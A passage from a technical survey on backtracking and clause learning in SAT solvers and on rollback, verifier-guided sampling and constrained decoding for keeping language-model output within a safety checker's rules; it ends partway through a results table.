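All three are correct. The first is the most useful because it fixes the value of $s$ for the rest of the search. The second applies only while $p$ is false. The third sends the solver back only one level, much as chronological backtracking would.

A nogood with $k$ literals excludes a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all possible assignments. Two literals exclude a quarter of them and ten exclude less than a thousandth, so a long nogood may never apply again.

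Drescher and colleagues tested whether a solver should deliberately look for short records or long jumps. They modified clasp, a solver for a related kind of logic problem, and ran it on 11 classes of problem, with five shuffled versions of each instance and a limit of 600 seconds per run. Preferring reasons from early levels shortened the average record from 47.2 literals to 44.5 and lengthened the average jump from 1.89 levels to 1.99, but it reduced conflicts by only about 1%.

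A simpler rule, based on the average level of each reason, reduced conflicts by about 11% on the instances that every version solved, but it timed out 31 times, compared with 26 for the unmodified solver. Drescher and colleagues found no clear winner, although the unmodified solver was the fastest overall, partly because its code was better optimised.

The jumps were short, averaging 1.03 levels in one class of problem, so almost every jump there undid a single decision. A solver can benefit from recording a dead end even when it jumps back no further than a chronological step.

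### Which records to keep

Every clause the solver records adds work, because the solver consults its clauses each time it propagates. It gradually slows down if it keeps them all, but it has to repeat old failures if it deletes the wrong ones.

*Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers* (Audemard and Simon, 2009) proposed a way to predict which learned clauses would be useful. Its measure, literal block distance or LBD, is the number of different decision levels among a clause's literals when the solver learns it. In the example, $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$ has one literal from level 1 and one from level 3, so its LBD is 2. A clause with hundreds of literals can have a low LBD if they come from only a few levels. Variables from the same level often depend on one another, so the solver is likely to set them together again. A long clause with a low LBD can therefore apply much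 more often than its length suggests.

Audemard and Simon counted how often a solver called MiniSat used its learned clauses. On average, a clause with an LBD of 2 took part in the analysis of later conflicts 1,827 times, and a clause with an LBD of 4 did so 136 times. Clauses with just two literals averaged 2,452 times, but they accounted for only 20% of the propagations from learned clauses, compared with 40% for clauses with an LBD of 2.

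They then changed how MiniSat deleted clauses and ran it on 200 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The original version solved 70. It solved 74 when it deleted clauses more aggressively, 79 when it used LBD to choose which ones to delete, and 82 when it did both. Their solver Glucose, named after the "glue clauses" with an LBD of 2, uses both changes.

Later tests suggest that LBD matters less than having some reliable rule for protecting the best records. In *Learn to Unlearn*, Gstrein, Pollitt and colleagues (2025) varied the deletion policy in Kissat, the solver that won the main tracks of the 2024 SAT Competition. They used the competition's 400 problems, half of which are satisfiable (have a solution), and a limit of 5,000 seconds.

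| Policy | Satisfiable problems solved | Unsatisfiable problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular selective deletion | 158 | 160 | 318 |
| Never delete | 141 | 134 | 275 |
| Periodically delete every learned clause | 154 | 104 | 258 |

A solver that always kept clauses of up to 10 literals solved 322 problems, and one that kept clauses with an LBD of up to 3 solved 315. Also keeping any clause used since the last deletion raised these totals to 328 and 324. Keeping recently used clauses helped every policy it was combined with, but did not work well by itself.

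On the unsatisfiable problems that all the compared versions solved, the solver that never deleted anything needed 30% fewer conflicts than the one with selective deletion, but it solved fewer problems overall because each step took longer. The solver that deleted everything needed more than ten times as many conflicts.

On satisfiable problems, deleting everything lost the solver only four problems out of 158. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that in these cases learned clauses mainly guide the solver locally and can soon be deleted. Text generation is closer to the satisfiable case, because a rollback system needs one safe response and rarely has to prove that none exists. If the comparison holds, a record of a failure would help most in the attempts right after it, and there would be little reason to keep it for long. The result does not show that records are unnecessary, though, because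 even the solver that deleted everything had its recent clauses available between deletions.

### Restarts and the cost of long jumps

A restart is the longest possible jump, returning the solver to level 0 but keeping its learned clauses. Researchers first used restarts to escape unlucky early decisions, because they thought a search had a small chance of getting stuck for an extremely long time. According to *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers*, that explanation is no longer considered valid for CDCL.

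Solvers now restart far more often, and phase saving usually brings them back to much the same part of the search. When a solver unassigns a variable, it saves the value and reuses it the next time it decides on that variable. In the example, the jump to level 1 unassigns $b$, but the next decision on $b$ will make it true again. Audemard and Simon say that a modern restart reorders the decisions, so the solver reaches the same region by a different path.

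The new order can also lead to better records. *Machine Learning-Based Restart Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* found that more frequent restarts lowered the LBD of the learned clauses, and that this improved performance. But the best frequency depends on the problem. Kissat alternates between periods with many restarts, which suit unsatisfiable problems, and periods with few, which suit satisfiable ones because they allow long, deep assignments.

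Phase saving preserves values, but the solver still has to make each decision and propagate its consequences again, which may take much of its time after a long jump. In *Chronological Backtracking*, Nadel and Ryvchin (2018) questioned whether long jumps were always worth this repeated work. They showed how a CDCL solver could learn the usual clause but go back only one level. In the example, it would return to level 2, keep $b$ and set $c$ to false there.

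This only partly returns to the older method. The solver still learns from every conflict, and it can backtrack to any level between the usual jump target and the level just below the conflict. Nadel and Ryvchin reported that the change improved both the solver that had won the latest SAT Competition and a leading solver for a related optimisation problem. A solver using the change won the 2018 competition.

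In *Generalizing CDCL with Graph Backtracking*, Coutelier, Hader and Kovács (2026) compared the usual jumps with chronological backtracking on 1,000 satisfiable map-colouring problems. Their solver failed to finish 16 problems within two hours with the usual jumps, and 11 with chronological backtracking. On the problems that every version finished, it took an average of 106 seconds with the usual jumps and 103 seconds with chronological backtracking.

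They also let the solver undo any decision involved in the conflict, along with everything that depended on it, while keeping the rest. The user gives each assignment a weight, and the solver chooses the change that erases the least weight. In their main example, the usual jump erases two heavy assignments, chronological backtracking erases one, and undoing an older decision erases neither. The best version needed 47% fewer propagations and 32% less time than the solver with the usual jumps, though running times varied widely between problems.

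That freedom can make a solver loop. Coutelier and colleagues show a case in which it undoes one decision, then another, and ends up where it began, because neither conflict produces a new clause. Their safeguard allows the solver to undo an older decision only if the conflict produces a clause it did not already have. Otherwise, it must undo the latest decision involved.

Erased work is harder to rebuild in text. A solver can restore a variable's old value exactly, but a language model will probably write something different the second time. The closest equivalent of phase saving would be to reinsert the erased sentences, which would work only if they still fit. A long rollback therefore needs stronger justification in text than in a solver, such as evidence that the shorter rollback points have low value.

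### What a record for text would need

The first requirement is a reason for each step. A solver can trace a conflict back to $a$ and $c$ because it knows which clauses forced $d$ and $e$. A language model samples every token, so every token counts as a decision and none is forced. Resolution therefore has no reason clauses to combine, and the only available record is the violation itself. To learn more, a system needs rules that connect earlier choices with later text. For the fake restaurant reviews, one such rule would be that if a response agrees to write reviews by invented diners, it will contain fake reviews. Someone has to supply or estimate these rules, and an estimated rule may have exceptions.

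With that rule, the system records only that the model must not agree to write the reviews, which covers all twenty reviews in any wording. Without the rule, the system might record that a particular sentence about soup must not follow two particular reviews. That record would also be correct, but the model could get around it by praising the bread instead.

Rawson and colleagues had a similar problem in theorem proving. Their first records listed the steps that led to a dead end, so the records did not apply when the prover reached the same situation by other steps. They changed the records to describe the situation itself. In their running example, three facts about the unfinished proof replaced a list of five steps, and the new record blocked any attempt in which those facts held. The equivalent for text is to record what the response is committed to, without its phrasing. Such records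 could also be judged, as in LBD, by how many independent choices they contain, since a dozen words that always appear together may express only one.

Short records don't always exist. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) generated 76,600 problems from 766 hardware designs and measured how solving time grew with problem size. It grew linearly for 333 designs, exponentially for 148, and somewhere in between for most of the others. On the linear designs, the solver usually built up a small set of clauses that summarised what each part of the problem implied for the rest, so it seldom had to return to that part. On the exponential designs, the sampled summaries also grew exponentially. Short records could exist for a refusal policy that depends on one or two facts about a request, but they might not exist for a judgement about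 the overall tone of a long story.

A record also has to include the conditions under which it holds. Rawson and colleagues' prover searches for proofs up to a certain depth, then repeats the search with a higher limit. It discards its records each time, because a combination that fails at one depth may lead to a proof at the next. Similarly, "do not write reviews by invented diners" may be right for a restaurant's web page but wrong for a novelist who needs such reviews for a scene. The system has to store the request as part of the record or discard the record when the request changes.

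Sharing records between responses is also risky because a record from one response could interrupt another that was going well. Solvers that run in parallel and share clauses have a similar problem. Pollitt (2024) notes that an incoming clause can force a solver to backtrack and disrupt its search.

### How a false alarm becomes a lasting ban

Learning is guaranteed to remove no solution only if the original constraints are correct. Suppose the third clause in the example, $(\lnot d \lor \lnot e)$, came from a checker's false alarm, and $d$ and $e$ are acceptable together. The derivation is still valid, so the solver still learns $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$. That clause excludes two acceptable assignments, in which $a$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ are all true and $b$ is either true or false.

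When the checker raises a false alarm, a system that keeps no record of dead ends wastes one attempt, and the next may use slightly different words and pass. If the system does keep a record, it skips that next attempt for as long as the record lasts, so the checker's mistake is not corrected.

A false learned clause can cause errors even after the solver deletes it. Suppose the solver has recorded the false clause $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$ and later learns, correctly, that $c$ must be true. The clause then forces $a$ to be false. This conclusion depends on no decision, so the solver never undoes it, even if it later deletes the clause. If $a$ is true in every real solution, the solver will report that no solution exists.

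False records also accumulate. StreamGuard wrongly flags 4.5% of benign responses that are worded like unsafe ones. If each wrong flag produced a record and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false record after 50 such responses would be $1 - 0.955^{50}$, or about 90%.

A false ban does more damage when it is more general. Banning one exact sentence leaves the model plenty of other ways to make the same point, but banning a decision, such as discussing medication doses, blocks every response that depends on it. The short records that save the most work therefore also do the most harm when they are wrong, so a system should require more evidence before keeping one, such as several failures with different wording or a second checker's agreement.

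If each record were stored with its evidence, like the justifications in Stallman and Sussman's program, the system could correct errors discovered later. When a reviewer overturned a verdict, the system could withdraw the record based on it and any records derived from that one. Records also need an expiry date, because some errors will go unnoticed. Kissat's results on satisfiable problems suggest that letting records expire might do little harm.

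## Sampling theory for rollback with an imperfect checker

Choosing a rollback point is partly a sampling problem, because a language model's response has to obey the safety rule and also resemble what the model would otherwise have written. A constraint solver, by contrast, can stop at the first solution it finds, however odd. A system that refused every question about bread would never break a safety rule, but nobody would use it. Sampling theory can also handle a checker that makes mistakes.

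As before, $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing the complete response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The target is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{V(x)},$$

where $V(x)$ is the value before the first token. Unsafe responses get probability zero, and safe ones keep their probabilities relative to each other.

The simplest way to sample from this target is rejection sampling, which generates complete responses until one is safe. It needs $1/V(x)$ responses on average, which is practical when $V(x)$ is 0.9 but impractical when it is one in a billion.

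### What a checker for unfinished text can save

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a process verifier, a checker for unfinished text, can reduce the number of queries needed to generate text that satisfies a constraint. Its proofs assume a perfect verifier, which accepts a prefix exactly when at least one ending satisfies the constraint.

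In the simplest example, a generator writes $D$ random bits and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Rejection sampling needs $D$ calls to the generator per attempt and succeeds once in $2^D$ attempts, so it takes $D \cdot 2^D$ calls on average. With the process verifier, the system can redraw each bit until the verifier accepts it, which takes two draws per bit on average, or $2D$ calls in total. For $D = 20$, the average number of calls falls from about 21 million to 40.

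A perfect verifier of this kind would help little with ordinary text, where real dead ends are rare. Botta and colleagues also prove that accepting or rejecting one token at a time changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable strings, so the samples can deviate from the target distribution even when the verifier is perfect.

### Going back a fixed distance

For their experiments, Botta and colleagues trained a checker and added rollback with two settings. The stride $B$ is the number of tokens to erase, and the quota $Q$ is the number of rollbacks allowed per response.

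1. The model samples a token and adds it to the prefix.
2. If any quota remains and the checker rejects the prefix, the system erases the last $B$ tokens, including the new one, and reduces the quota by one.
3. The model then writes $B$ replacement tokens greedily, without checks, and returns to step 1.

Once the quota runs out, the model continues without checks. The rewriting is greedy because the model made more mistakes after unusual prefixes, and the most likely tokens make a prefix more typical. Greedy rewriting also means repeated rollbacks don't reach further back. If the checker rejects the first token after a rewrite, the second rollback erases all but one of the greedy tokens, and greedy decoding writes the same tokens again.

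The first experiments used strings of 32 round and square brackets that had to balance. The researchers trained a small model on strings with mostly round brackets, then asked it to complete strings with many square ones. They collected prefixes after which the model had written a wrong bracket, erased some more tokens from the end of each, and let the model sample the rest.

| Tokens erased before the wrong bracket | Correct completions |
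|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

All of these prefixes still had a correct completion, so a solver looking for the cause of the dead end would have replaced only the wrong bracket. Going back further more than doubled the success rate because it reached prefixes with a higher value. However, the prompts contained at least 25 of the 32 brackets, so erasing eight always removed part of the prompt. A chat system can't rewrite the user's request, so it would probably gain less.

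The trained checker was a single-layer classifier that read the model's internal state. On the same difficult prefixes, a quota of one raised accuracy to 42.1% with a stride of 2 and 60.4% with a stride of 6. With a quota of four, accuracy reached 51.8% and 92.1%, respectively.

On 10,000 new prompts with many square brackets, the model made 240 errors without rollback and 179 with a quota and stride of four. When the researchers replaced greedy rewriting with resampling, it made 246. Erasing and resampling did not reduce errors in this test, much as plain retries helped little in CARE. The researchers examined 225 of the errors that remained with rollback. In every case the quota had run out, so a better checker could not have corrected them.

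A longer stride did not help in the second task, where CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) wrote test cases for a short Python function. The score is the number of distinct correct test cases divided by the 800 requested.

| Checker | Stride | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% |
| Random verdicts | 4 | 66.3% |
| Trained | 4 | 71.4% |
| Rule-based, always correct | 4 | 71.9% |
| Trained | 10 | 62.2% |

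All the rollback runs in the table had a quota of four. The trained checker did almost as well as the correct one, so checker errors cannot explain much of the remaining failure. Botta and colleagues suspect that the generator was the bottleneck, because every unnecessary rewrite gives it another chance to make a mistake. They also got better results by rolling back only when the checker was very confident of an error.

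The differences are not large compared with the noise. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points without rollback and 4.6 with a stride of ten. With a different sampling setting, strides of four and ten scored 63.9% and 62.2%, both well above the 50.4% without rollback. The best stride evidently depends on the task, and the algorithm includes no method for finding it.

### A random walk over prefixes

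*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents VGB, a method that replaces the fixed stride and quota with a backtracking probability derived from the checker's scores. VGB treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, the children of a prefix are its one-token extensions, and the leaves are complete responses of $H$ tokens. Generation is a random walk on this tree, and each move either adds a token or removes the last one.

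Let $\hat V(y)$ be the checker's estimate of the value of prefix $y$. VGB gives each possible move a weight:

- The weight for adding token $a$ is $p(a \mid x, y)\,\hat V(ya)$, the model's probability for the token times the score of the longer prefix.
- The weight for going back to the parent is $\hat V(y)$, the score of the current prefix.

It then picks a move with probability proportional to that move's weight. From the root it can only move to a child, and from a complete response it can only move back to the parent. In the version with a proof, the walk also stays where it is half the time, a technical device to ensure that its distribution converges.

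The forward weights add up to the average score of the continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the scores are exact, this average equals the score of the prefix itself, so the odds of going back are even. Suppose instead that the checker gave a prefix 0.9 and its continuations average 0.1. Given a move, the chance of going back is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.9.$$

With the two scores swapped, it is 0.1. So the walk tends to go back when the continuations score lower than the prefix did, rather than whenever a score is low. Such a drop suggests that the checker scored the prefix too high.

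Low scores matter on the way forward, because they make the walk less likely to enter a bad prefix at all.

The weights also give the right distribution over complete responses. Multiplying each weight by $p(y \mid x)$, the model's probability of writing the prefix $y$, gives a flow of $p(ya \mid x)\,\hat V(ya)$ from $y$ to $ya$ and the same flow from $ya$ back to $y$. When flows match in both directions, the stationary distribution, which is the share of time a walk spends at each point in the long run, is proportional to the total flow on that point's connections.

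A complete response is connected only to its parent, so its share of the walk's visits to complete responses is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,\hat V(y)$. If the checker is exact on complete responses, $\hat V(y) = r(x,y)$ and the share matches the target $p^*$. Errors on unfinished prefixes can slow the walk but do not change how often it visits one complete response compared with another.

Sinclair and Jerrum introduced the original version of this walk in 1989. They used it to draw random solutions to constraint problems such as SAT, given only a rough count of the solutions that extend each partial assignment. VGB uses values instead of counts, and weights solutions by the model's own probabilities instead of choosing uniformly among them.

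### Errors that compound and a checker that is late

If the scores are exact, a sampler doesn't need to backtrack. It can match the target distribution perfectly by choosing each token in proportion to the forward weights. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of this forward-only method going wrong when the scores are slightly off.

In the first example, the model writes the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no $c$. In the target distribution, $a$ and $b$ are therefore equally likely. The checker is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in $a$ by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$.

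With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the forward-only sampler picks the letter a with probability $1.1/2.1$, about 0.524. Over 400 letters it writes about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of roughly one standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters the shift is nearly five standard deviations, so almost every response has more a's than a typical response should. This is error amplification, in which the distance from the target grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it approaches its maximum.

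VGB is also more likely to add an a than a b, but the high score then raises its chance of going back, and the two effects cancel in the long run. Away from the two ends of the tree, that chance is 0.512 after an a and 0.488 after a b.

In the second example, the model writes random bits and the checker is one step late, giving each prefix the value its parent should have had. The target uses a graded reward rather than a yes-or-no rule. It favours responses with more ones, so each bit should be a one with probability 0.73. But all the candidates for the next bit get the same score, so the checker has no effect on the forward-only sampler, which writes ones half the time.

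The late score still contains information about the previous bit, and VGB can use it. VGB backtracks with probability 0.65 after a zero and 0.41 after a one.

Late scores are a natural problem for text because the detection point often comes after the decisive step. If each row of the sourdough table is one step, a checker that was one step late would give 0.99 to "People who skip this step are" and 0.40 to every step that could follow. VGB would then go back with probability $0.99/(0.99 + 0.40)$, or about 0.71.

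### What the guarantee requires and what it costs

The main theorem about VGB has two conditions. The checker must be exact on complete responses, and its score for every unfinished prefix must be within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true value, in either direction. Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that about

$$H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

moves are enough, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If the walk is at a complete response when it stops, that response comes from a distribution within $\delta$ of the target. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

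The walk stops at a complete response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, so the system may have to run it about $H$ times, for a total of around $H^3$ moves. A known modification makes the walk stay longer at complete responses, which reduces the total to $H^2$.

The bound contains $H^2$ because a walk that is as likely to go back as forward takes about $H^2$ moves to cover $H$ levels. For a response of 500 tokens, this is 250,000 moves before constant factors, and each requires scoring many possible next tokens. Checker errors of up to a factor of two multiply the bound by 16.

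Rejection sampling generates about $H/V(x)$ tokens. Ignoring constants, VGB generates fewer tokens only when $V(x)$ is below about $1/H$, or one in 500 here. If a model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, rejection sampling needs only 1.1 attempts on average. The theory is therefore most useful when safe responses are extremely rare, such as under a rule that nearly every sentence would break by default.

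A second theorem does not assume an exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over prefixes of target responses. Its bound grows with $H^5$, and its guarantee is weaker. VGB will give most of the target's responses a reasonable fraction of their probability under the target, but its overall distribution may differ from the target.

Particle filtering can provide such a guarantee without rollback. It writes many partial responses side by side, and at each step it drops those with low scores and copies those with high ones. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves a guarantee for this method that essentially matches the main theorem for VGB. Particle filtering runs the model in $H$ rounds, and the work within each round can be done in parallel, while VGB has to make its moves one after another.

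### Experiments with VGB

In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete response it reaches. This is much faster, but the proof no longer applies and the distribution may be biased.

They also tested this version on bracket strings. The model had trained mostly on square brackets and had to complete a prompt of 16 round brackets. Each method produced 3,000 completions, using a trained checker and no exact final check.

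| Method | Correct | Distinct correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward-only sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-scoring of 8 tokens at each position | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the best-scoring token gave the most correct strings, but only 18 different ones. VGB was nearly as accurate, and its strings were far more varied. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by 80%. But in a separate test of how closely each method matched the target, the version with momentum did no better than forward-only sampling.

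With an exact final check, rejection sampling would need about 600 steps for each correct string on this prompt, so VGB's saving is modest. In a test on 12 prompts where the model alone succeeded 1% to 10% of the time, VGB took between 315 and 508 steps on average, and rejection sampling took between 276 and 981. VGB was faster on ten of the 12 prompts. It also matched the positions of opening brackets in the target better than forward-only sampling did on all 12.

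Another test used a trained checker that behaved like the late checker. The model wrote bits in blocks, and the last bit of each block depended on whether the sum of the others was odd or even. A response was acceptable only if every block ended in zero. The checker quickly learned to recognise a bad final bit, but was slow to learn to predict it from the sum of the earlier bits. At that stage of training, a forward-only sampler has a 50% chance of ruining each block, so it completes eight blocks correctly about once in 256 attempts. VGB found acceptable responses in less time, and its advantage grew with length. The theorem does not cover this case, because the checker gives a positive score to prefixes whose true value is zero.

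The results on ordinary text are weaker. When a small model wrote Python test cases, VGB's error in matching the target's distribution of lengths was 69.8, versus 92.2 for forward-only sampling, but the two methods were about equal in variety and in the types of data they used. In another task, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. A judge model rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from forward-only sampling. None of these experiments tested a safety rule.

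### One step back or a long jump

VGB needs much less information than backjumping. It keeps no conflict set or record of failures, and chooses each move using only the scores of the current prefix and its continuations. A single false alarm can invalidate the proof that a backjump is safe, but VGB can still reach a safe prefix that the checker has underrated, as long as the prefix's score is above zero.

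VGB's disadvantage is that it goes back one step at a time. Suppose the response with fake restaurant reviews agrees to the request at the start, but the checker's scores stay level for the next 150 tokens and fall only in the third review. Over that stretch, the walk is equally likely to move forward or back, so it would take about $150^2$, or 22,500, moves to return to the decision. Backjumping would return there directly if the cause were known. VGB can reduce the number of moves by using longer steps. If the same stretch were ten sentences and each step were a sentence, the walk would need about 100 moves.

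With exact scores, the walk would rarely have entered that response. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, prove a related result for search, where the goal is to reach an acceptable answer in the fewest steps on average. Although their model allows an algorithm to resume from any earlier state, an optimal algorithm never has to go back more than one step. It only needs to keep its best state so far, generate one step from it, and withdraw that step if the new state is no better.

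This algorithm needs only the exact expected number of steps remaining from each state, and knowing more about how the states connect would not make it faster. In this setting, long jumps and failure records can therefore help only by compensating for errors in the scores.

Azarmehr and colleagues allowed for such errors in their experiments. Their practical version can return to any earlier state, strongly favouring those with good scores, because a search that could undo only its latest step might get stuck after one misjudgement. Tree of Thoughts, a search that keeps several partial solutions at each stage, solved 74 of 100 arithmetic puzzles. Their method solved 81 and used about 20% fewer tokens. They did not test how much of the gain came from being able to go back more than one step.

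*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk, under the same kind of limit on checker errors, to models that can fill in the positions of a text in any order. Backtracking therefore need not always remove the last token first.

### Errors that VGB does not tolerate

The most damaging error is a score of zero for a prefix that could still end safely. The weight for entering that prefix is then zero, so the walk never reaches the safe responses that begin with it. If a guard model returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the system treats these outputs as scores of one and zero, every false alarm causes this error. If the guard always gives the same output for the same text, a false alarm excludes the prefix permanently, even though VGB keeps no records.

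Replacing zeros with a small positive score removes the ban, but the sampler may then need many more moves. If a score can be wrong by a factor of 100, the bound on the number of moves grows by a factor of $100^4$, or a hundred million.

Scores can also be very accurate by ordinary measures and still be useless. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which only one string of $H$ bits is acceptable and the checker scores every prefix in the first half as zero. For $H = 40$, no score is off by more than one millionth. But the true values in the first half are just as small, so the scores don't give the sampler the guidance it needs there, and finding the string takes exponentially many queries. A score's usefulness depends on its ratio to the true value.

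Average accuracy on the model's own responses is not enough either. Researchers usually train these checkers on such responses, most of which may look nothing like the rare acceptable ones. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the checker is almost perfect on average over the model's normal output, but its scores give no information about how to finish an acceptable response. They prove that no algorithm can get close to the target from those scores alone. A low mean squared error on the logarithms of the values also does not guarantee success.

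Azarmehr and colleagues found a similar limit in their search model. Random errors do little harm if they are independent, because the algorithm can score a state several times and average the results. But if an adversary can change each estimate of the number of remaining steps by a fixed percentage, the search can take exponentially long. This is consistent with the theorem about VGB, because a small percentage error in the number of steps can be a large error in the probability of success. If each of 100 remaining steps succeeds half the time, misjudging their number by 10% changes the estimated probability that they all succeed by a factor of about 1,000.

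A guard model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since it may misclassify the same phrase the same way every time. Scoring the text repeatedly would not correct these mistakes.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) measures a checker's quality by its Bellman error, which reflects how inconsistent a prefix's score is with the scores of its continuations. The paper proves that the computation needed for sampling can grow exponentially with length unless this error is small.

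The guarantee also depends on the check of the complete response. If that check wrongly accepts a harmful response, it becomes part of the target, and VGB will sample it as often as the model's probabilities imply. A checker with the wrong standard can make answers less accurate than using no checker. In one example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a model was asked a question about dictionary guide words, and a majority vote over its unguided answers was correct. The checker gave higher scores to reasoning that confused alphabetical order with related meanings, and guided sampling settled on the wrong answer.

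## Recording failed prefixes without distorting the text

VGB keeps no record of failed attempts, so it can enter the same bad prefix many times. The simplest record is a ban on the token that completed the violation. The system sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others to sum to 1, and continues from the same prefix. This is called masking, or constrained decoding, and programmers use it mainly to make models produce valid code and data formats. Usually a checker finds every next token that would break the rule and masks them all before the model picks one.

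### What masking does to the probabilities

Suppose a model opens its response with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, 99% of continuations break a rule. After B, none do. A response is safe and opens with A with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and it is safe and opens with B with probability 0.1. Among safe responses, the share that open with A is therefore

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 8\%.$$

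With masking, 90% of responses still open with A. Neither opening breaks the rule, so the system masks nothing at the first step. After generating A, it masks the 99% of continuations that break the rule, and their probability goes to the remaining 1%. Responses that the model would have written 0.9% of the time now make up 90% of the output.

The correction is to weight each token by the value of the prefix it leads to, as the forward-only sampler does when its scores are exact. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the resulting probability for token $v$ after prefix $y$ as

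$$p^*(v \mid x, y) = p(v \mid x, y)\,\frac{V(x, yv)}{V(x, y)},$$

so A, which reduces the value from 0.109 to 0.01, falls from 90% to 8%. Masking only distinguishes prefixes whose value is zero from all the others. There is no general shortcut to the exact values, since *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem, even for very simple rules.

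The distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes, and is small if the mask removes only unlikely tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each step adds to the distortion, and adds more when the model gave little probability to the tokens that remain. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) even argues that masking a model's final answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones.

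Masking can produce text that satisfies a rule but defeats its purpose. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write short texts without a given vowel. With masking, the model misspelled words to leave the vowel out, as in "computionl modeles", or used Cyrillic letters that look the same. Masking a list of banned insults might well produce misspelled insults.

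### Subtracting a failure from every ancestor

Park, Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). Their algorithm, ASAp, keeps a tree of failed prefixes. Each node holds the share of the model's continuations from that prefix that the system has not yet ruled out. Call this share $R$. It starts at 1 everywhere, and a failure changes it as follows:

1. The system adds the failed prefix to the tree and sets its $R$ to 0.
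2. It reduces $R$ for the parent by the probability of going from the parent to the failed prefix.
3. It carries the reduction up to the root, multiplying at each level by the model's probability of taking that branch.
4. When it samples again, it gives each token the probability $p(v \mid x, y)\,R(yv)/R(y)$.

This is the correct formula with $R$ in place of $V$. Because untested text counts as safe, $R$ starts too high and falls towards the true value as failures accumulate.

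In the example, suppose that every bad continuation of A begins with the same token, X. After one failure, the system sets $R$ to 0 for the prefix AX, which lowers $R$ for A to 0.01 and $R$ at the root to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.109$. On the next attempt, the model opens with A only 8% of the time. Although the failure occurred at X, the model now usually changes its opening, so the effective rollback point has moved to the start of the response. Subtracting the failed prefix's probability from $R$ finds this point without the conflict set that a backjumping solver needs.

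The correction helps only if the system returns to the opening, and published accounts of ASAp differ on whether it does. Melcer and colleagues describe a version that discards a failed response and starts again. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes ASAp as completing each response by masking and using what it has learned only in later ones. The first response to open with A would then keep that opening. This would explain why *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes ASAp as needing thousands of samples to approach the target distribution. On one of that paper's tasks, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking.

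Parys and colleagues' own method, CARS, always discards a failed response and restarts with the reduced probabilities. They prove that its accepted responses, including the first, follow the target distribution exactly, because subtracting failures doesn't change the relative probabilities of safe responses. At every position the model reaches, CARS also records all the next tokens that the checker rejects, including those the model did not choose. In a toy grammar for sums such as 1+0+1, recording only the failed string "0++" rules out 9% of the model's output, while also recording the other invalid tokens along the way rules out more than 60%.

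CARS took about 440 attempts to generate 100 valid XML files, while rejection sampling had not finished after 2,000. In a test on 1,034 database questions, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote correct queries 57.8% of the time with CARS and 52.5% with masking. Rejection sampling was as accurate as CARS but needed 2.06 attempts per query, compared with 1.11 for CARS.

### Choosing the rollback point by a test

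Restarting after every failure throws away good text. Melcer and colleagues designed Approximately Aligned Decoding, or AprAD, to keep as much of it as the new probabilities justify. After recording a failure in the tree, AprAD goes through the failed response from its first token and keeps each token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{probability after the update}}{\text{probability before the update}}\right).$$

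It replaces the first token it rejects with one drawn from the tokens that have become more likely, and generation continues from there.

In the example, the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.083, so AprAD keeps A about 9% of the time and otherwise switches to B. If it keeps A, it must replace X, whose probability is now zero. Overall, 9.1% of its responses start with A, slightly above the correct 8.3%, because AprAD runs the test only after a failure and so doesn't test responses that start with A and happen to avoid X.

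Melcer and colleagues compared the methods on 25 prompts that each banned a vowel. Human raters scored the quality of the text from 1 to 5, whether or not it obeyed the ban.

| Method | Quality | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.0 |
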